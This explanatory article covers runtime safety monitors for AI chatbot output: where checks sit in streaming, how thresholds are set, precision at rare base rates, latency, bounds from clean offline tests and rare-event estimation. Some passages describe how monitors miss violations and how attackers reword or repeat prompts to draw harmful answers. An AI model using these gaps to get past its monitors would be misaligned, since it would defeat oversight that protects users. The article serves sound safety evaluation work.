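# Runtime safety checks on AI-generated text: rare violations, added delay and how the checks are tested

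## What a runtime check does and where it sits

A runtime safety check automatically inspects the text an AI system writes while people are using it. The generator is the AI model that writes the text, for example in a chatbot or a customer-service assistant. A second program or model, the runtime monitor, reads the generator's input or output and can flag, block or report it. The monitor looks for violations, which are outputs that break the content rule in force, whether a legislature or the developer wrote it.

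Developers also look for violations before release through offline testing, in which they run the generator on prompts they have chosen or sampled and examine the answers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Guardrails* gives two reasons for adding runtime checks to this testing: a filter in live use can catch edge cases that testing missed, and its logs of blocked text are evidence of how the system behaves with real users. Layering safeguards in this way is called defence in depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers are adopting it to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

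### Where a check can act

A harmless question to a chatbot, such as how toxic a garden pesticide is, will usually get a harmless answer. But *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes how such an answer can turn, several paragraphs in, into a route for synthesising a dangerous chemical.

A monitor can read the prompt before the generator starts. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical request path in which one check passes or blocks the prompt, the generator writes an answer, and another check reads the answer before it goes back to the user. Blocking at the prompt takes little computation because the service never has to write the answer. Here, though, the prompt check is right to let the question through, because the problem is in the answer, which has not been written yet.

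The generator then writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* Some models produce "reasoning" tokens before the final answer, and the user may have nothing to read until those are finished.

A service can deliver the whole answer at the end, or it can stream the answer by passing on tokens as they arrive. Streaming shortens the time to first visible text, which is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first words of the answer. People notice that wait. Streaming has little effect on how fast the generator writes. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* likewise distinguishes the time to the first token, which streaming cuts, from the gap between later tokens, which stays about the same.

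Streaming also means that a monitor may have to judge an incomplete answer. Some monitors score every token, while others wait for a chunk of tokens. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes software that by default collects 200 tokens, about 150 words, before running the check. It also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so that the monitor can read a sentence that crosses the boundary in full. For the second chunk, the monitor therefore reads tokens 151 to 400, while the user receives only tokens 201 to 400.

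A single setting in that software determines whether each chunk of text is checked before or after it is displayed. If the check comes first, the user never sees a blocked chunk, but no words appear until the first chunk is complete and has passed. If display comes first, words appear immediately, but the user has already seen a chunk by the time the monitor flags it and stops the stream. In the pesticide case, the user could be left with the first steps of the synthesis but not the rest.

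A more cautious service holds the entire answer until the monitor has checked all of it. This gives the monitor the most context possible, but the user sees none of the answer until the check finishes. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this approach for high-assurance uses. It recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, but warns that violating text may appear briefly before a check catches it.

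The remaining option is to check the text after the user has seen all of it. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from a group at Alibaba, notes that a decision made after the text has gone out cannot undo the exposure. The service can still log the violation, send it to a human reviewer, or act against an account that keeps producing such material.

Runtime checks can be blocking, meaning that text must pass the check before it appears, or after-the-fact, meaning that the check runs once the text has appeared. The same monitor can be used for both. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a service that returns an answer together with its scores. A developer who reads the scores before displaying anything has a blocking check, but one who streams the answer has an after-the-fact check, because the scores arrive only when the full text is complete. The scoring step can also fail and return an error instead of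 a score, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to show or withhold an unchecked answer.

A monitor can examine the generator's internal state while the generator runs, without reading any text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), puts guardrails of this kind in a separate class. Small classifiers that work this way are called probes. Services can also use a cascade, which chains a monitor that needs little compute to a more accurate one that needs more.

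### From a score to a decision

A monitor usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning greater confidence that the text is a violation. The developer turns this score into a decision by picking a threshold and flagging any text that scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

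Google advises against using 0.5 as the default threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when the thing the filter looks for is rare, as violations are in the output of a well-trained generator. Raising the threshold makes the monitor flag less harmless text but miss more violations, and lowering it does the reverse. Because both error rates depend on the threshold, a figure for how many violations a monitor catches means little without a figure for how much harmless text it flags at the same setting.

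A check may use many thresholds. *PGuard* sets them separately for each category of harm, and separately for prompts and answers. Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI tells developers that it will keep upgrading the model that produces its scores, and that rules that depend on particular score values may need recalibrating.

Deciding from scores whether to flag an answer is harder while the text is unfinished, because a monitor that scores every token has hundreds of chances to fire on a long answer. Lenin and colleagues point out that a single threshold will fire on an isolated spike, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful answer of two or three tokens. Their rule flags an answer if any one token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row both score at least 0.70. It would pass scores of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.20, but it would flag 0.75 followed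 by 0.80, or a single 0.98. Once flagged, an answer stays flagged regardless of the later tokens.

The same paper describes two mistakes that arise only with streaming. An answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A monitor that fires on those words may cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless, but if it waits for more text, it may correctly flag a harmful answer only after the procedure is on the screen.

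When a check flags text, the application decides separately what to do. It can stop the stream, replace the rest of the answer with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it for review.

### Counting the mistakes

The table below uses counts to illustrate the terms for a monitor's errors. It adapts a hypothetical deployment in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026). A generator gives 100,000 answers, 100 of which are violations, and a monitor checks every answer.

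| | Violations | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are violations before any monitor acts, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. OpenAI notes that a refusal can cause a false flag because it discusses the thing it is refusing to help with.

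A recall of 90% and a false-flag rate of 1% sound respectable, yet only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, about 8%. The formula for that share, which statisticians call precision, is

b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-flag rate. When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Run the same monitor where 1% of outputs are violations, and nearly half its flags (47.6%) are correct, though nobody has touched the monitor.

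People are bad at guessing this result because they tend to ignore the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied it to programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small installation where 2 in every 100,000 log records came from an intruder. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson worried that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false. A blocking check has no officer reviewing its flags, so a false flag harms the user, who loses a harmless answer.

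Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The monitor in the table classifies 98,991 answers correctly, or 98.99%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. The percentage of passed answers that are clean is not much more informative, since it is 99.99% with the monitor and 99.9% without it.

These rates also depend on the test cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* cautions that a test built from deliberately difficult harmless cases may overstate how often a monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. Base rates are seldom known exactly, so the paper recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of them.

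### How long the monitor takes

A service normally gives each step a latency budget, the longest delay it will allow for that step. The average delay is a poor way to check whether a monitor stays within its budget, because it can hide very slow requests. Dean and Barroso, in *The Tail at Scale* (2013), imagine a server that typically responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second for the slowest 1 in 100 requests. If the other 99 all take 10 milliseconds, the average is about 20 milliseconds, though no request takes close to that time. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest requests. It often comes from other programs competing for the same machine or from time spent in a queue, and has little to do with the request itself.

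Occasional slow checks matter more when an answer has to wait for several checks. In Dean and Barroso's example, each server takes over a second to reply 1% of the time, so a request that needs replies from 100 servers takes over a second 63% of the time. A chatbot answer will need fewer checks than that. But if it goes out in ten chunks, each with its own check, and each check has a 1% chance of being slow, the answer has nearly a one in ten chance of at least one slow check, assuming the slow ones occur independently.

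### Three separate questions

People easily confuse how often the generator breaks the rule, how often the monitor misses a violation, and how long the monitor takes. If the generator produces no violations in offline testing, that is evidence about the generator, but it doesn't measure the monitor's recall, because there were no violations to catch or miss. Speed isn't evidence of quality either, since a monitor that approves everything would be the fastest.

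The first two questions are hard to separate in tests of complete systems. If a tester sends harmful prompts and the system refuses them, the generator may have refused them all without the monitor blocking anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how to distinguish the two contributions. It also points out that a block rate on harmful prompts should be paired with one on harmless prompts, because a defence that blocked everything would score perfectly on the harmful set.

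The base rate and the recall together determine a figure that matters to users, the share of all answers that are violations and get past the monitor. This share is b × (1 − r), or 10 in 100,000 answers in the table. A developer can lower it by improving either the generator or the monitor, but neither improvement makes the check faster.

A blocking check adds its full running time to the response time because, as Pal and colleagues explain, the prompt has to pass before the generator acts and the answer has to pass before the user sees it. In the service in the table, all 100,000 requests are delayed. The checks stop 90 violations and block 999 harmless answers, while nearly all the other requests end with the answer the user would have received anyway, slightly later. If offline testing has found no violations, the base rate may be far below one in a thousand, in which case the checks stop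 fewer violations but still delay every response by the same amount. This raises the question of why a developer would accept the delay for so few stopped violations, or why a law would require it.

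## What clean offline tests can show about rare violations

Suppose a developer runs a generator on 10,000 test prompts, grades every answer and finds no violations. The base rate could be zero, but it could also be one in a million or one in 20,000, because a test of this size would probably find no violations at either rate. The test does rule out high rates, and a short calculation gives the upper limit.

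### The rule of three

Call the violation rate p, and assume that every answer is an independent draw with the same chance p of being a violation. One answer is clean with probability 1 − p, so n answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a statistician rejects any value of p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

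(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If all n answers are clean, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean answers in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations a day at that bound, with 10 million answers a day |
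|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the real number may be far lower. But the developer with 10,000 clean answers can't assume that it is. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the service would produce 1,000 violations a day, and the test would still find no violations 37% of the time.

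The last row is an example of a general rule. To show with 95% confidence that a service will average less than one violation over its next N answers, a developer needs about 3N test answers with no violations. At 10 million answers a day, a developer who can tolerate 100 violations a day needs only about 300,000 clean test answers.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age band. For a text generator, the subgroup might be a topic. If only 200 of the 10,000 test prompts concern self-harm, the bound for that topic is 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifty times the overall bound.

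### One prompt, many possible answers

The rule of three treats each answer as a single draw, but chance affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the generator writes. A generator normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many safety tests take only one answer per prompt and so reveal little about the others.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks. For each request, they first took the single answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

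| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models and every request was an attempt to get something harmful, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic at a large service. But on the single-answer test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and Phi-4 only slightly safer, and neither comparison holds when the models are sampled repeatedly.

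### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) based a forecasting method on this hidden variation. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that the generator refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, while another might have a probability of one in a billion. Both would almost certainly pass a test that samples one answer per query, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is 100,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

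The developer first estimates this probability for every query in the test set. They can sample many answers to each query and count the harmful ones or, with much less computation, calculate the probability that the generator assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then rank the queries by these estimates. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value represents roughly the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents roughly the worst in 100.

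The aim is to extend this ranking to the worst query in 100,000, which the test set is too small to contain. Jones and colleagues rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. They assume the one known as Gumbel and convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, the top of the distribution should then follow a straight line:

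ln S = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in live use. This gives a forecast score of −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of what it was. If these scores follow a straight line, it falls to two-thirds again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the research, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to estimate how cold it is further down.

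Risk also comes from queries other than the worst one. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the combined risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

#### How the forecasts compared with outcomes

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making the substance. They divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each small set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large one, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The generators were two Claude models of the time and their untuned base versions.

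The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Accuracy improved with larger test sets, and 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method.

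Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they missed every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Going from 10,000 test queries to one day of service at 10 million answers already spans three orders of magnitude, and a year of service adds two and a half more.

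#### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of the forecast error to noise that usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, that score is on average rarer. The fitted line therefore overstates how fast risk rises with the number of queries. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this as an error that favours safety.

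Two other sources of error can cancel that margin. If the true relationship bends, the straight line can be too high or too low. If live use contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, the line describes only the ordinary queries and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in 100 million that makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion live prompts would contain about a hundred.

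They also tried the method on real prompts that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, marks as toxic. The risk score was the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one split, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

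This record is worse than the one Jones and colleagues reported, perhaps because of the choice of queries. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from a single instruction, so the large set held more queries of the same kind, whereas real users' queries are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the generator until its failures follow the line more closely. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with very little change to the model. A developer who hasn't done this can't depend on the method's usual bias towards over-prediction as a safety margin.

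### Making rare violations common enough to count

Importance sampling is a more direct way to estimate a rare rate. The tester samples from a different model that produces violations often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the real generator gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives one every second try. The altered version makes harmful answers 5,000 times as common, so each should count as 1/5,000 of a violation. About 250 of 500 answers from it will be harmful, and 250 × (1/5,000) / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real generator would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

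In practice, every answer has its own weight. If p(x) is the probability that the real generator writes answer x, q(x) the probability that the altered version writes it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The altered model is hard to choose. If it rarely writes some kind of harmful answer that the real generator does produce, the sample will usually contain no answers of that kind and the estimate will be too low. When one does appear, it gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps.

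ARC, an AI alignment theory group, published an early comparison of such methods for language models in 2024. Its researchers Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make small models of one to four layers output a particular token, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values, but ARC still considered extrapolation useful when nobody can find an example of the bad output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found that ARC's main extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events. The 2026 paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, eight steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in 100 million.

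Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to full harmful answers. They create an unsafe version of the generator, one less likely to refuse, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The importance weights become erratic when this version differs too much from the original, so they move it partway back, for example by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, they matched the estimates from brute-force sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

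That saving applies to one prompt at a time, and the same paper shows that rewording a prompt can greatly change the result. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, it was 19%.

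#### Later gains

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) report savings of up to 30 times on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They blend the model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse, measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a nearly straight line as the original model's share rises, though they warn that this is an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. The 30-fold figure comes from a task in which the method had to sort prompts that gave no harmful answer in 100 tries, picking out those that would give at least one in 100,000.

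Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train an altered model to produce the rare event while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. For events with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, they needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of plain sampling, including training. Plain sampling needs about 100 billion answers to estimate a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10%.

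These events, however, were appearances of a chosen token in the output of models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues chose them because their true rate can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. The true rate of an event such as "gives usable instructions for a weapon" can't be calculated this way. Yang and colleagues also note that the lowest non-zero reference rate in Angell and colleagues' work was one in 10,000, and warn that their own diagnostics can look normal while the altered model is missing whole categories of the event.

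In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original generator rather than an altered model. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a violation and drop some of the others. They adjust each answer's weight to keep the estimate unbiased. On one story prompt with a toxic-output rate of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version that relied only on the toxicity score was worse than plain sampling.

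This approach has an advantage when the content rule changes. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected under a strict definition of toxicity for a looser one that covered more outputs. Estimates from methods that sample from an altered distribution, including Angell and colleagues', were about 60% off because their samples concentrated on the old definition. Most versions of the new approach stayed within about 2%.

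All of this work needs access to the generator's internals or its token probabilities, which a developer has but an outside tester may not. Even a 20-fold reduction, if it held for a whole service, would only bring the 30 million answers in the table above down to 1.5 million.

### Certifying a rate of one in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to certify systems based on statistical bounds on their failure rates. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and define the inputs it applies to, and the developer would then show by sampling that the system stays below that rate. Their example is aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and they discuss certifying a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence.

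One proposal is to calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of answers tested. To show with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹ after a test with no failures, the developer sets t = 10⁻⁹ and e^(−2nt²) = 0.01, which gives n = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ answers. The zero-failure calculation behind the rule of three gives n = 4.6 / 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, for the same target.

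At 10 million answers a day, the 4.6 billion needed for the zero-failure test would take 460 days to collect, and the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ needed under Hoeffding's inequality would take about 630 million years. Both calculations are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality requires far more answers because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, even one as variable as a coin toss, and doesn't use the fact that a very rare event hardly varies. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For a rate this low, it makes certification impossible, while the zero-failure test is only very expensive. If a single violation occurred during that test, the developer would need about 6.6 billion answers in total to support the same claim.

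Levy and Perl's framework also has a shortcut that needs fewer samples. It makes small random changes to an input, fits a bell curve to the highest confidence the system gives any wrong answer, and estimates the failure rate from the curve's tail. They report that the bell curve often doesn't fit for language models when the changes are typing errors. In one comparison, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than a rate of one in a billion.

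The certificate covers only the inputs the authority has defined, and it excludes deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl's design includes a runtime monitor that detects when conditions move outside the certified range and switches the system to a safe fallback.

### Where live use departs from the test

Every bound so far assumes independent samples. If a developer collects 10,000 answers by running 100 prompts 100 times each, those answers aren't independent samples of what users will see. If violations depend mainly on the prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.03%. Writing prompts from a handful of templates causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The cleanest design is to draw prompts at random from real traffic and collect one answer to each.

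Real traffic also changes. Suppose that after the test, a new kind of request grows to 0.1% of traffic, and the generator answers 1% of those requests with a violation. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would then produce 100 violations a day from these requests, and a clean test on the old mix could not have revealed them, no matter how large the test was. Checking that the new traffic broadly resembles the old isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close on standard measures of overall similarity and still differ greatly in their rarest, worst cases.

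Offline tests on randomly drawn prompts don't predict how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker searches for bad prompts. If a request gets a safe answer 9,999 times in 10,000, someone who repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a script can make that many attempts. Rewording the request is quicker still, as the jump from one in a million to 19% suggests. If the attacker publishes a prompt that works, it may become common. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they say adaptation could make forecasts fail.

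The evidence also applies to only one version of the generator. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Changing the instructions that a company places before each conversation can matter too, since they are part of every prompt. A developer who releases a new version every month and wants to show a violation rate below one in 10 million would have to grade 30 million fresh answers each month.

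Finally, a test can count only the violations that its grader, human or automated, recognises. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only 60% of violations, a clean result supports a bound of 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, so after 10,000 clean answers the violation rate could still be as high as 0.05%. This correction assumes that the grader misses violations at random. A larger test won't reveal a kind of violation that the grader can't recognise at all.

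Graders also flag harmless answers by mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce 300,000 false flags in a test of 30 million, and people would have to review them before anyone could call the result clean. Angell and colleagues used automated graders and list the graders' mistakes as a source of error in their estimates.

### When offline evidence could be enough

A service with a fixed set of answers can avoid the sampling problem. If a company's assistant chooses from 500 prewritten answers, staff can read all 500 and then need to test only whether the assistant picks a suitable one. The same holds for a service that generates its answers in advance and stores them.

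Sampling can also be enough for a small service with steady, cooperative users. Suppose an internal tool gives 1,000 answers a day to a company's staff. If the developer draws 30,000 prompts from its logs and a reliable grader finds no violations in the answers, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is one in 10,000, or at most about one violation every ten days. That may be acceptable if the worst likely violation is a rude remark, but not if it is a dangerous medical instruction. The developer would also have to repeat the test when the model or the staff's work changes.

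Clean offline tests are much less useful for a large public chatbot, which faces attackers, shifting traffic and frequent updates. The required test would also need more answers than the service produces in a day. The developer could take suitable samples from live use, since a service with 10 million answers a day produces 30 million in three days, all from the current model and in reply to real prompts. Grading those answers would give better evidence than any offline test of the same size, but that grading would itself be an after-the-fact check.

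## Calculating when a check is worth its delay

A blocking check makes every user wait so that a few violations never appear. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the violations would have done. One way to decide is to average the gains and losses over all answers. By this expected-cost rule, a check pays if

p × r × H > d × v + f × c + k

The left side is the harm that the check prevents per answer, which is the base rate p times the monitor's recall r times H, the average harm from one violation that a user sees. The right side is the cost per answer. Each user waits an extra d seconds, at a cost of v per second. The monitor also blocks a share f of harmless answers, at a cost of c each, and uses computing that costs k per answer.

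H is usually the hardest of these to estimate. A developer can start instead from the value of H at which the two sides are equal:

H = (d × v + f × c + k) / (p × r)

The check pays if a typical violation does more harm than this break-even figure.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumed.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---:|
| Answers a day | 10 million |
| Base rate (p) | 0.001% |
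| Recall (r) | 95% |
| False-flag rate (f) | 0.05% |
| Added delay (d) | 0.2 seconds |
| Cost of a second's wait (v) | $0.002 |
| Cost of a wrong block (c) | $0.05 |
| Computing cost per answer (k) | 0 |

The generator produces 100 violations a day. The monitor catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks about 5,000 harmless answers. Users wait a total of 2 million extra seconds a day, or about 5.8 hours for each violation caught. At $0.002 a second, or $7.20 an hour, the waiting costs $4,000 a day, and the wrong blocks add $250. Dividing the $4,250 total by 95 gives about $45, so the monitor breaks even if each violation it catches would have caused about $45 of harm.

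A developer might judge that a rude remark does less than $45 of harm and that a wrong dose of medicine does far more. The same check would then be worth running to catch wrong doses but not to catch rude remarks.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the example | Break-even harm per violation |
|---|---:|
| None | $45 |
| Base rate of 0.1% | $0.45 |
| Base rate of 0.0001% | $447 |
| Recall of 50% | $85 |
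| Delay of 1 second | $213 |
| Delay of 0.02 seconds | $7 |
| False-flag rate of 1% | $95 |
| Wrong blocks cost $1 each | $95 |
| Computing costs $72 per million answers | $52 |

The base rate can change the result the most because clean offline tests put only an upper limit on it. The break-even harm is about $1.50 if the base rate is 0.03%, the upper limit from 10,000 clean answers, and about $450,000 if the rate is one in a billion.

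Waiting makes up 94% of the cost in the original example, so the result also depends heavily on v. Under the rule, 10 million delays of a fifth of a second count as 556 hours of lost time. If users don't notice such a short delay, v is close to zero and the break-even harm falls to less than $3. The delays that real checks add vary widely, as a later section shows.

Computing costs matter less here than delay. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) puts the price of having a language model review a million requests at $72. Per request, that is worth only 0.036 seconds of waiting at the assumed rate, and the review takes several seconds. The computing bill can grow quickly, however, if a monitor rereads everything so far at each check. The amount of text it reads then rises with the square of the number of messages, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). The same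 arithmetic applies to chunks of an answer, so a monitor that rereads the answer after each of 20 equal chunks reads 210 chunks' worth of text.

A developer can also choose where to run the check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that checking only high-stakes decisions raises the effective base rate. If one product in the example had 5% of the traffic but 80 of the 100 violations, a check on that product alone would catch 76 of those 80 and break even at about $2.80, while the 20 violations elsewhere would go unchecked.

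The answer may differ for the company and society. If a violation does $200 of harm to a user but costs the company only $20, the check is worthwhile overall but loses the company money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes how much a profit-seeking AI provider spends on safety. The provider has some incentive to spend because its business customers bear safety costs and will pay more for a safer model. In this analysis, competition between those customers generally raises safety spending. Audits and fines raise it too, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption.

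### Acting on flags that are mostly wrong

Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flags in the example are correct, or 1.9%. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, shows how hard it is to improve on this when violations are rare. The paper examines tools that US courts use to predict violent reoffending, but its result holds for any classifier. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, r/f, which measures how much more often the classifier flags a real case than a harmless one. For a share α of flags to be correct, the ratio must be at least

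α/(1 − α) × (1 − p)/p

At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be correct, and Pollanen estimates that the court tools reach 2 to 6. The monitor in the example has a ratio of 1,900, but at its much lower base rate it would need about 100,000. To reach that with the same recall, it could make only about 95 false flags a day. Rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies wouldn't help, because the answers would stay in the same order of risk.

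Blocking can still be worthwhile when precision is low. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned documents out of a generator's search results, derives a threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a miss costs R times as much as a wrong block, the filter should block anything whose probability of being harmful is at least 1/(1 + R). At $45 for a miss and $0.05 for a wrong block, R is 900 and the threshold is 0.11%. When 1.9% of flags are correct, the average probability of harm among flagged texts is 1.9%, well above the threshold.

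The delay doesn't affect this threshold because the user has already waited by the time the score arrives. If a violation did only $20 of harm, blocking the flagged answers would still make sense, but running the check would not.

Assuming each human review costs $1, reviewing 5,095 flags would cost more than all the waiting. The formula in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* includes a charge for each case sent to review, which stops the filter from escalating everything.

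### When the monitor and the generator fail together

The rule multiplies p by r, which is correct only if r is the monitor's recall on the violations this generator produces. Recall on a benchmark of harmful text may be much higher. A well-trained generator already refuses most obviously harmful requests, so its remaining violations may be subtle ones that the monitor also tends to miss.

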